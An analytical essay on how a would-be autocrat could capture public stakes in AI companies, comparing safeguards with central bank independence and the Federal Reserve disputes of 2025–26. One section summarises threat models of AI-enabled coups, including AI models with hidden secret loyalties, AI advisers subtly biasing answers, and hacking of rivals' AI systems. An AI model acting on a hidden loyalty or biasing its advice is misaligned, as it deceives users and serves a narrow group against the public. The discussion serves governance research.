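# How to stop an autocrat from seizing public stakes in powerful AI companies

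## How a public stake in an AI company could become personal power

A public stake is a holding of shares or special rights in a company by a government or a body it created. States have owned parts of oil companies, railways and banks for generations. In 2026, politicians and executives in the United States began proposing public stakes in the companies that build the most capable AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested a "public wealth fund" in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump said on June 5 that the government might take shares in OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. By July, OpenAI's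 chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly floated a stake of 5% in each leading company, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

Supporters of a public stake want the public to have a share of the wealth and a say over the technology. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share in what AI models earn because the models learned from the books, code and conversations of millions of people. He adds that voting shares would let the public block decisions that hurt it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public equity for its "civic dividends". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies, for their part, want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and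 weak profits.

Whoever holds the public's shares in an AI company decides how to vote them and where the money from them goes. A would-be autocrat, meaning a leader who tries to remove the checks on personal rule, could want a stake for the votes and the money, just as a democratic leader does.

### What a shareholder can and cannot do

An ordinary share gives its owner both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on dividends and the proceeds of a sale. Control rights are the power to vote, appoint directors or veto company decisions. Companies can issue shares that separate these rights. Non-voting shares pay their holders but give them no say, while shares with ten votes each can let a founder with a small stake outvote everyone else. A golden share lets its holder, usually a government, veto specified decisions, however little of the company it owns.

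Even shareholders with full voting rights control a company only indirectly. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company. A shareholder cannot give engineers orders, read unpublished research or use the product for free. American law also generally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever nominated them.

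Take an imaginary AI company that is worth $1 trillion, pays $20 billion a year in dividends and has ten directors.

| | 5% stake, no board seats | 50% stake, five board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividends | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Value if sold | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Shareholder votes | The other owners can always outvote it | Can block any motion that needs a majority; needs one more vote to pass one |
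| Board decisions | None | Can block any decision that needs a majority; needs one more director to make one |

A 50% stake brings in ten times as much money as a 5% stake, but it increases control by far more than that. A 5% holder can't decide anything, while a 50% holder can block almost any decision, though it can't yet run the company alone. It would need only one more director on its side to do that, and a president who also awards the company's contracts and appoints its regulators has ways to win that director's support.

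Real AI companies do not yet pay out like this one. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so a government that wanted cash soon would have to sell shares or borrow against them. A pension fund with a 5% stake can complain or sell, but a president whose government holds the same stake can also cancel a contract, delay a licence or invoke emergency powers. If Zuckerman is right about the companies' motives, their executives will also be looking for favours in return. A government with little formal control over a company can therefore have a good deal of informal control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of "corporate-government fusion" in response to the Sanders plan, but a much smaller stake could contribute to it too.

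### Four routes from a stake to power

A leader could use income from a public stake for patronage, which means buying loyalty with public resources, such as a contract for a friendly firm, a grant for a friendly district, or a payment to voters just before an election. Leaders can do this with tax money too, but a legislature normally has to vote on the budget, and income from a fund may escape that vote. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund in the Sanders bill would be worth $7 trillion. At a rate of 5%, a fund of that size would pay out $350 billion a year. The danger depends largely on who chooses the recipients. A leader would have far more to bargain with if the money went to "strategic projects" than if every resident received an equal payment, which would offer a leader little beyond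 the credit.

Votes and board seats let a leader steer the company itself. In a steel company, that might mean keeping a plant open in a marginal constituency. In an AI company, it can mean changing how the product behaves, because developers write documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that set out what a model should do and whom it should obey. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, says the most obvious arrangement is for a project's governing board to have the final word on changes to the constitution and on what it means where it is unclear. A director's vote would then affect which orders an AI system refuses, and could also affect what it tells people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI advisers might come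 to subtly bias their answers towards the companies that built them. A leader who can steer the company could have the answers biased in their own favour in the same way.

Privileged access covers both the models and what insiders know about them. Developers already use some unreleased models internally, and a director would hear about their abilities, their weaknesses and the customers waiting for them. A government can get some of this access without owning shares. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government asked developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. As Lichtenberg stresses, this was a request. A company could in principle decline, but that is harder when the person asking controls half the board. So a stake probably adds less to a government's access than to its power to steer the company, but it would make that access harder to withdraw.

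A leader can also use a public stake to give jobs to relatives, party donors and former aides, because someone must manage the fund, sit on the boards, vote the shares and draft the contracts. The salaries are a reward, but more importantly, these appointees decide where the money goes and how to vote the shares, so appointments deserve suspicion even when the stake is small. Non-voting shares give the government no vote in board elections, but an office must still manage them, and a loyalist can run that office.

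### An opponent who keeps to the rules

Safeguards for a public stake need to address democratic backsliding as well as military coups. Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, as 80,000 Hours points out. Backsliding all the way to dictatorship is also rare, but it is more likely than a coup and much harder to see. An elected leader removes checks on their power one at a time, and each step has a respectable reason and the backing of a statute, a vote or a court ruling.

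Imagine a fund that owns 20% of several AI companies and has a board of nine experts with long terms. In the first year, two terms expire and the president fills the seats with allies, as the law provides. In the second, the legislature shortens the remaining terms in the name of accountability. By the third, the board's new majority has ended the fund's practice of abstaining at shareholder meetings and begun voting "in the national interest". In the fourth, two of the companies replace their chief executives. Nobody has broken a law, and newspapers have covered each change as a separate, minor story, but one person now directs the fund. This outcome is usually called capture, meaning that a leader or clique gains effective control of an institution and uses it for its own ends.

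An opponent like this defeats safeguards that would stop a cruder one. A rule against illegal orders does nothing if the orders are legal. If an ordinary majority can repeal a rule, a leader who has that majority can remove it. This is the reason for entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by writing it into a constitution. A safeguard that relies on a watchdog's courage can fail if the leader appoints the next watchdog. It is therefore more useful to test a design against several years of a patient president whose party controls the legislature than against the president who signed it.

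### Why AI could remove the need for helpers

Slow capture is vulnerable because it takes a lot of people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds on the same observation about seizures of power in general. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to process the paperwork and engineers to maintain infrastructure, and any of them can refuse. AI could do their work instead, so a small group, or perhaps one person, might take or keep power without persuading anybody. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He started with how people stage coups without AI, because the argument depends on how much those plotters needed other people.

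During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably averted something much worse. Officials who stall have a similar effect. Large bureaucracies also limit what any leader can do with them, because they are slow and prone to leaks. A workforce of AI systems trained to follow instructions would not have these limits. It could also sift enough surveillance data to prosecute political enemies on a scale that human investigators could never manage.

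The 80,000 Hours profile describes three ways to gain control of military AI. Developers might openly train it to obey a head of state rather than the law. Someone might build in a secret loyalty, so that the system behaves normally until the person it secretly serves needs it. Or a group with far better AI than anyone else might hack the systems that others run. Each has some connection to a public stake. Board seats give influence over whom a model obeys, loyalists on the payroll could help hide a secret loyalty, and early access to the strongest model would be useful to a hacker.

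A government doesn't need a stake in an AI company to use its models. Forethought's policy post cites reports that the American military has already used Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. But I think control rights could give a leader more power than buying AI does, because they could remove one of the few outside parties able to refuse. A seller may refuse to supply a model for domestic surveillance, and a customer has to accept the seller's terms or argue about them, whereas an owner with enough votes helps write them.

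The argument about coups is still a forecast, and it has serious doubters. AI may never become capable enough to replace armies and ministries. This doubt has weakened since June 2026, when, Lichtenberg reports, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. But running a country takes more than skill at software, and nobody has shown that AI can keep control of a capital city. Power may also stay spread out if several companies remain close in ability and sell to everyone, because a leader's opponents would then have AI about as good as the leader's. Institutions may adapt too. Legislators, judges, journalists and generals all stand to lose from a seizure of power and will fight it if they can see it coming, though they are less likely to see it if change is fast and secret.

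Plotters may hesitate to rely on an AI system if they suspect it has goals its makers did not intend, for fear that it will act against them. That would deter a sudden coup more than slow capture, since a leader who adopts AI one ministry at a time can test it as he goes. Mature democracies have a good record of resisting coups, but if coups fail there because too many people would have to join in, that record is evidence of safety only as long as coups still need that many people.

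Even without a coup, a leader who needs half as many willing officials can take the lawful-looking steps faster and with fewer resignations to alarm the public.

### The danger of leaving AI wholly private

Refusing any public stake would not solve the problem, because AI could also free a chief executive from needing other people. Forethought's note on world government considers a private company that builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and then improves it very quickly. By default, either the chief executive or the company's own governance would control the system. If the chief executive controlled it, autocracy would be likely. If the company's governance did, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or begin to ignore it. Even if the board held firm, the largest shareholders would be in charge, and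 they are a small part of any society. Nobody has designed or tested company law as a restraint on political power.

OpenAI has conceded a milder version of this concern. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) warned that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site.

The danger from company executives seems to me smaller today than the danger from presidents, because governments have armies, police and the power to tax, and companies do not. According to Forethought's note, a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling, because its government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over by force. The policy post likewise treats government as a special problem because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence. But this should not reassure anyone who hopes to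 keep AI away from an autocrat by keeping it private, because the takeover that restrains an executive also gives the company to whoever holds office, probably in haste and with no safeguards prepared.

Safeguards against one danger can also worsen the other. 80,000 Hours observes that more government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier. Choosing between voting and non-voting shares involves the same tradeoff. If the public holds non-voting shares, a captured fund cannot steer the companies, but neither can an honest one, and the executives keep all the control they had before. Voting shares would let the public restrain the executives, but someone has to cast those votes, and the president must not be able to quietly replace that person.

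## Central bank independence across countries: what protects it and how it erodes

Central banks are the best-documented case of a state giving officials a valuable power and then trying to keep politicians away from it. A central bank issues a country's money and sets its main interest rate, and many countries have laws that forbid ministers to dictate that rate. Such laws create legal independence, which is protection from political control written into a statute or constitution. Practical independence is the freedom the bank actually has. Researchers have scored both across many countries and decades, and their scores can show how well written protections hold up against a determined leader.

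### Why governments tie their own hands

A politician who controls the interest rate can cut it before an election. Borrowing gets cheaper, people spend more, firms hire, and most of the rise in prices comes after the vote. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that even a government that sincerely wants low inflation will fail to deliver it if everyone knows it can change its mind. Economists call this a commitment problem because the best plan to announce today is not the best plan to carry out tomorrow. Robert Barro and David Gordon built the idea into a model of inflation in 1983.

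In their model, inflation raises employment only when it is higher than expected. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people.

Suppose a government scores its country's economy in points. Inflation of π percent subtracts π²/2 points, and each percentage point of inflation above what people expected adds 4 points because it creates extra jobs. The total score is 4 × (π − expected inflation) − π²/2.

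| People expect | Government delivers | Value of extra jobs | Cost of inflation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +16 | 8 | +8 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 | 0 | −16 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best by breaking it and creating 4% inflation. People can work this out, so they expect 4% from the start. Keeping the promise would then cause a recession and score −16, so the government delivers the 4% and scores −8. The country gets inflation without extra jobs, and would have been better off with a government that couldn't break its word.

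In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who gives inflation twice as much weight as the public does will choose 2% whatever people expected. People therefore expect 2%, and the country scores −2 instead of −8. Rogoff also found that a banker can be too averse to inflation, because someone who cares only about prices will tolerate too much unemployment after, say, a jump in the price of oil. The arrangement works only if the government cannot overrule or replace the banker when the banker becomes inconvenient.

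### How far the comparison with an AI stake goes

A government that buys into AI companies has a commitment problem of its own. It will promise to leave the companies alone, since founders and investors would otherwise put in less money and effort. Once they have invested, it can gain by using its shareholder votes to get a data centre built in a marginal district. Investors can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust the promise by itself. An honest government could do better by giving the votes to someone it can't direct.

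The comparison breaks down because the government in the model wants the result that commitment brings, and a would-be autocrat may not. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* that leaders will accept the economic damage of controlling a central bank if control stops the bank from restraining them. Rogoff's remedy suits a government that wants to bind itself, but a safeguard against autocracy has to bind a later government that doesn't want to be bound.

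Misuse of an AI stake would also be harder to detect than misuse of a central bank. Inflation figures are published every month, and investors who distrust a central bank sell the country's bonds. No similar signal would show whether a fund had voted its shares in the interest of the public or the president. A leader could use a captured stake more selectively, to reward or punish a single company, whereas a cut in interest rates affects everyone who borrows.

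It is also unclear who would play the conservative banker. The nearest equivalent is a fund manager who cares only about returns. That manager would refuse to do favours for a president, but would also ignore the safety concerns that are a main reason for the public to hold voting shares.

### Scoring the law

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the standard measure of legal independence in 1992. They asked 16 questions about each central bank's statute and scored each answer from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence) (Romelli, *Trends in central bank independence*, 2024).

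| Heading | What the questions cover | Share of the weighted index |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, right to hold another office | 20% |
| Policy formulation | Who sets monetary policy, who wins a dispute with the government, the bank's part in the budget | 15% |
| Objectives | How much priority the law gives to stable prices | 15% |
| Lending to the government | Limits on the amount, length, interest rate and recipients of loans | 50% |

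A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, for example, and one of less than four years scores 0. The total depends heavily on how the headings are weighted. A bank that scores 0.9 on lending and 0.3 on everything else gets 0.60 on the weighted index, but only 0.45 if the four headings count equally. A bank can therefore have a respectable total even if the president can easily replace its governor. For a public stake, the governor heading is the most useful place to start, because control over appointments applies most directly.

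Romelli's index expands the older 16-question index to 42 questions. The added questions cover board members other than the governor, including whether their terms end at different times, as well as the bank's finances and its duty to report. He applied the index to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found 370 reforms, of which 279 raised independence and 91 lowered it. On the older index, the average score rose from 0.39 in the 1950s to 0.68 in 2018–2023. Since 2016, he counts 35 increases and 7 decreases on his own index, despite louder political attacks on central banks.

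Garriga (2025), *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, gives a less optimistic picture, based on 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga coded 345 reforms that raised the weighted index and 74 that lowered it. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 lowered it. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela had some of the largest falls. The countries that earlier datasets left out tended to be more authoritarian and to have weaker central banks, so older studies probably overstated how independent the world's central banks were. The reforms since 2000 strengthened every part of the index except the one about the governor. Legislatures were more willing to limit lending and narrow the bank's goals than to make its governor harder to remove.

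A lower score does not always mean that a leader has attacked the bank. Romelli's index falls when a central bank starts supervising commercial banks, as several did after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2018, New Zealand added a second goal to its central bank's inflation target and gave a Treasury representative a place on the committee that sets policy. That also counts as a loss of independence, but it is hardly a step towards dictatorship. Indices can also disagree about the same bank. Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* reports "striking differences" for some banks among indices that mostly descend from the 1992 original.

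### Watching what happens to governors

Because statutes might mislead, Cukierman and his colleagues also counted how often central bank governors changed. If the law promises governors five years but the country gets a new one every eighteen months, the law is not protecting them. But low turnover doesn't prove independence, since a governor who does whatever the president asks can stay for decades. Turnover rates also don't distinguish retirements from dismissals.

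In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) used news reports to classify all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They called a change politically motivated if the government had pushed out the old governor over policy or chosen the new one for political reasons. By that test, 50 changes were political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies, and at least three quarters in four countries. Governors replaced in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 years for other outgoing governors. Of the new governors appointed in political changes, 30% belonged to a political party when they started, compared with 4% of other new governors.

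The classification involves judgement, and it is not limited to autocrats. It also counts as political the decision by Mauricio Macri, Argentina's newly elected president, to replace the governor he had inherited in 2015. Still, it allows a direct test of legal protections, and Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no correlation between a country's legal score and the share of its governor changes classified as political.

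They then followed each economy for two years after the announcement, comparing it with countries that had had no recent change of governor and adjusting for earlier trends. After political changes of governor, interest rates fell, inflation rose and economic growth picked up for a while, which is what a leader facing an election wants. The lasting damage depended on whom the leader chose. Forecasts of inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point, relative to comparison countries, when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, but barely moved when a political appointee was orthodox. Minimum qualifications for the job may therefore limit the harm even when a leader controls the appointment, although a loyalist with a good CV can still meet them.

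### Pressure without dismissal

Leaders often pressure a central bank without replacing its governor. For *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, Binder (2024) searched regular country reports from two business-information firms for accounts of political pressure on 118 central banks in each quarter from 2010. By late 2019, about 39% of the banks had come under pressure at least once. The share under pressure averaged 6% per quarter and peaked at 14% in early 2019. The journal version, *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021), adds that governments nearly always wanted looser policy, meaning lower interest rates.

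Legal independence made no visible difference to how often a central bank came under political pressure. Turkey's central bank had a legal independence score of 0.9, near the top tenth of the world, and faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Pressure was less common in countries with strong checks and balances, and the best predictor of it was a nationalist leader or ruling party. Inflation tended to rise after pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suspects that the dispute made the public doubt the bank would resist next time, which would mean that pressure can make an institution less useful even if it doesn't give in.

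Country reports include only pressure that somebody notices. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses archival records to track personal contacts between US presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. There were more than 800, according to Maryland Today's *UMD study presidential pressure on Fed boosts inflation down the road*. Richard Nixon had 160 in five years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

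A president may meet with the Fed just to discuss a banking crisis, so a meeting isn't necessarily an attempt at pressure. Drechsel therefore started from a case where the motive is well known, Nixon's campaign to get easier money out of the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns. He put the contacts into a statistical model of the economy and used that episode to identify which changes in contact reflected pressure. He found that this kind of pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time but, unlike Bolhuis and colleagues, he found no gain in economic activity. Because the method relies heavily on one president, it offers little evidence about how a different president would apply pressure or how a different chair would respond.

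### Populists and leaders who own their party

Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, argue that a populist who doesn't mind a public fight can usually win concessions from a central bank without changing its legal status. Using country reports, they find that interest rates fell and inflation rose after populist governments put pressure on a bank, but neither happened after pressure from other governments.

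*Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and finds that when populist rhetoric grew within a country, its central bank's legal independence score fell, by 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 on Garriga's. The gap between those figures is a reason not to rely on either one. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. Scheurer and colleagues think this is because a dismissal is conspicuous and alarms investors, while threats and legal changes can achieve the same thing with less backlash. If so, a watchdog that looks only for dismissals will miss most of the interference that matters.

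Frantz and colleagues think the structure of the leader's party matters more than the rhetoric. They study personalist parties, which exist mainly to advance one person's career. To avoid circular reasoning, they scored each party on facts from before the leader took office, such as whether the leader had founded it. The chance of pressure for easier money in a given quarter rose from about 1% to about 4% as personalism increased from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Adding a measure of the party's populism hardly changed the result, and populism itself had no clear effect in the same test.

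They also examined central bank laws in 101 democracies from 1991 to 2020. Moving from a party like George W. Bush's to one like Donald Trump's was associated with a fall in legal independence of roughly 1% a year. The effect was largest where legislatures and courts were weak, and indistinguishable from zero where they were strong. They propose that politicians who owe their careers to the leader don't resist, so other institutions have to. A rule requiring the legislature's consent therefore gives a public stake little protection when the leader's own party runs the legislature.

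### Six routes of erosion

Leaders have weakened the independence of central banks in at least six ways, and each has an equivalent for a fund that holds shares in AI companies.

| Route | What the leader needs | Equivalent in a fund with AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A legal ground, or courts that won't object | Firing the fund's head or a trustee |
| Early resignation | Enough pressure to make staying unbearable | A trustee quits after the president overrides a vote |
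| Packing the board | Vacancies, or the power to add seats | Allies fill seats as terms end |
| Changing the law | A majority in the legislature | A new duty to invest in "national priorities" |
| Public threats | An audience, and a believable threat | Warnings to trustees before a shareholder meeting |
| Prosecution | Influence over prosecutors | An inquiry into a trustee's expenses or mortgage |

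Many statutes allow central bank officials to be removed only for cause, meaning for stated failings such as neglect of duty. Turkey's president has nevertheless dismissed a series of governors, and in 2025 Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board. Leaders who can wait for terms to end have less need to fire anyone. Bolhuis and colleagues cite earlier research in which reforms that gave central banks more legal freedom went together with more political appointments. Politicians who could no longer give the bank orders chose governors they liked instead. Staggered terms slow this down, but a leader who wins two or three elections can outlast them.

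Threats can also decide whether a governor stays when a term ends. For two decades, every governor of India's central bank had received a two-year extension after the first three years. Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 without one, after weeks of public attacks. That kind of departure does not show up in any legal index of central bank independence, because the statute did not change.

Prosecution is the least studied threat to central bank independence. Indices of legal independence cover statutes, so they don't capture criminal investigations. Schnabel (2026), in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, notes that Jerome Powell warned of "legal attacks" on the Federal Reserve at his last press conference as chair. Prosecution is a particular problem where officials can be dismissed only for cause. If misconduct is the only ground for dismissal, a leader has a reason to look for it,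 and an accusation may be enough to make an official leave.

In Argentina the routes combined, and the law changed only after the people who might have objected to it had gone. As Binder recounts, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the central bank's reserves in 2010 to pay for government spending. The governor, Martín Redrado, resigned that January, and someone more compliant replaced him. In 2012 a new charter gave the bank extra goals and dropped a rule that had kept reserves out of the government's reach. The board could now decide how much the bank needed to hold, and the government could borrow the rest.

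Argentina's leaders wanted access to money, which fits a wider pattern. *Fiscal Populism and Monetary Policy Rules* (Jácome, Magud and colleagues, 2026) uses data going back to 1960 and finds that left-leaning populist governments were associated with more central bank lending to the state, which was in turn associated with much higher inflation. An AI fund would be a similar temptation for leaders of any party. If the rules let the fund lend to the government, or let its trustees declare some of its assets surplus, a leader could spend the money without selling any shares.

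### Whether the law matters where courts and parties are weak

Rogoff, the economist who proposed the conservative banker, wrote in 2019 that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*). Much of the evidence supports this view.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson, argues that reform should do little in countries that already restrain their leaders, because policy there was never very bad, or in countries where nothing restrains them, because the leader will ignore it. Reform should help mainly in countries between these extremes. The paper studied 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, 40 of which had made their central banks more independent, and found that reform lowered inflation mainly in that middle group. It also found signs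 of a "seesaw effect", in which government spending tended to rise where reform reduced inflation. Leaders who had lost one way of buying support seem to have used another. A president who can't direct an AI fund's votes could likewise turn to contracts and licences.

In 2015, Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks compared democracies and dictatorships using an index of legal central bank independence that covered 83 countries by Romelli's count. They expected legal independence to have more effect in democracies, because an opposition and a free press can expose a government that breaks the rules. They found that it was associated with slower money supply growth in democracies but not in dictatorships.

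There is still reason to think that statutes help protect central banks. Binder found that legally independent banks face as much pressure as others, but this may be because two effects cancel out. The law may discourage some leaders from interfering, while forcing others to do in public what they could otherwise do with a phone call. A central bank that simply takes orders would also never appear in the data as a bank under pressure. Leaders keep changing these laws, which suggests that the laws constrain them. Across her full sample of 186 countries, including authoritarian ones, Garriga also found lower inflation where legal independence was higher, though she does not claim that one causes the other.

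She is right to be careful. Governments sack governors when inflation is high, so high inflation can cause turnover as well as result from it. A third factor may also explain both. Voters who hate inflation may elect governments that keep prices steady and protect the central bank, and capable governments may also do both. EconoFact, which publishes economists' briefings on policy, notes that countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* reports that attempts to weaken central banks have often coincided with financial collapse, pandemics or heavy public debt. Each of these can affect inflation by itself.

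The newer studies deal with part of this. Bolhuis and colleagues checked whether inflation was already climbing before a political change of governor and found no clear sign of it. But exchange rates were already moving, so they put little weight on their exchange-rate results. Drechsel relied on a president whose motives are on record, and Frantz and colleagues measured parties before their leaders took power. None of them could assign leaders or laws to countries at random, however, and personalist parties may do best in countries whose institutions are already failing.

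The evidence that political interference raises inflation is stronger than the evidence that any particular clause in a statute prevents interference. Copying a central bank's charter may therefore not be enough to protect an AI fund. Part of what protects a successful central bank may be a public that notices rising prices and blames the government for them. An AI fund would start without such a public unless its design gave ordinary voters a benefit they would notice losing.

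## The Federal Reserve under pressure, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, President Trump often said he wanted lower interest rates. He threatened to fire Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, and tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into Powell. Powell nevertheless served out his term as chair, and Cook was still a governor in November 2026. American law protects the Fed in several ways, and some of those protections helped much more than others.

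### Seven governors and twelve votes

Congress created the Fed in 1913 and reorganised it in the 1930s. Chief Justice John Roberts describes its two layers in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The lower layer is twelve regional banks, each owned by the commercial banks in its region, and the upper layer is a Board of Governors in Washington. The president nominates the board's seven members and the Senate confirms them, to staggered 14-year terms. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", which the statute does not define.

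A committee of the seven governors and five of the regional banks' presidents sets interest rates. Neither the White House nor the Senate chooses the bank presidents. A new chair therefore can't be sure of changing policy, as Fortune (2025) pointed out while Trump was looking forward to replacing Powell. The Fed also sets its own budget and funds it with interest on the bonds it owns, so Congress can't punish the Fed by withholding next year's money.

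### How many seats a president can fill

One governor's term ends in January of every even-numbered year, so a president who took office in January 2025 gets to fill one seat in 2026 and another in 2028. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two of the seven seats in a four-year term and four, a majority of the board, in eight years.

| Term ends in January | Governor in July 2025 | President who first appointed them |
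|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Adriana Kugler | Biden |
| 2028 | Jerome Powell | Obama |
| 2030 | Christopher Waller | Trump |
| 2032 | Michael Barr | Biden |
| 2034 | Michelle Bowman | Trump |
| 2036 | Philip Jefferson | Biden |
| 2038 | Lisa Cook | Biden |

Governors often leave before their terms end. A successor serves out the rest of the term and can then be appointed to a full one. Cook joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, and a year later Biden nominated her for a full 14-year term.

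A governor's departure helps a president more if the seat would otherwise have stayed filled for years. Kugler resigned in August 2025, less than six months before her term ended, so Trump filled a seat that was due to open soon anyway. He gave it to Stephen Miran, one of his White House advisers. Cook's seat would not come free until 2038, so removing her would have given him an extra seat to fill. Together with Waller, Bowman and Kugler's successor, Cook's replacement would have given him a majority of the board in 2025. Without that seat, he might have to wait for a majority until January 2028, when Powell's term as a governor ends.

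Four governors can't outvote the other eight members of the rate-setting committee. But the board approves the regional presidents and can remove them, and all of their five-year terms ran out in February 2026. A hostile majority on the board could have refused to renew the ones it disliked. Instead, in December 2025 the board voted unanimously to renew eleven of the twelve, and the twelfth was retiring. Trump's appointees voted for the renewals too. Appointees don't always do what the president who chose them wants, and Trump himself had picked Powell as chair in his first term. Still, the law staggers the governors' terms but ends all the regional presidents' terms on the same day, which is a weak point in an otherwise careful design.

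### Threats, a dismissal letter and a criminal inquiry

Trump targeted Powell first. In April 2025 he wrote on social media that Powell's termination could not come fast enough. Shares and the dollar fell, and within days Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In July the administration began criticizing the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters, which had reached about $2.5 billion. Waste or dishonesty over the renovation might be a better legal ground for dismissal than a dispute over interest rates, which would be a poor one.

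On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, who runs the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence, both at the same time, to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump demanded her resignation. On August 25 he sent a letter dismissing her, the first time a president had tried to fire a Fed governor.

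Cook denies the accusation, and no court has considered it (AP, 2026). She calls it a "manufactured pretext" to punish her for her votes on interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, has cited press reports that Trump and several cabinet members made dubious claims about their own main residences (Axios, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). The speed of the dismissal suggests that the White House spent little time investigating her mortgages.

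Cook refused to leave and sued. On September 9, a district judge ordered that she stay in office during the case. An appeals court let that order stand six days later, in time for her to attend the September meeting on interest rates, according to a timeline from the Economic Policy Institute. The Supreme Court then left her in place until it heard arguments.

In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about the renovation. He denied wrongdoing and said the threat was a response to the Fed's interest rate decisions. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. Republicans held the committee 13 to 11, so if Tillis voted with the Democrats, the vote would be tied and a nomination could stall.

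Later that month, Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed Powell, and Tillis kept his word. A federal judge threw out the subpoenas in March. Prosecutors closed the inquiry in April, Tillis lifted his hold, and the Senate confirmed Warsh in May. Warsh took the seat Miran had been filling. Powell said he would stay on as an ordinary governor for a time, and as long as he stayed, Trump had no fourth seat to fill.

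### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about a president's power to dismiss officials. The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Federal law let a president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired her and a Democratic colleague in March 2025 without alleging any of these, saying instead that their service was inconsistent with his priorities.

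In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners in this way. Roberts, who wrote for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. He reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so officials do it on the president's behalf. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials, he argued, only if the president can dismiss them.

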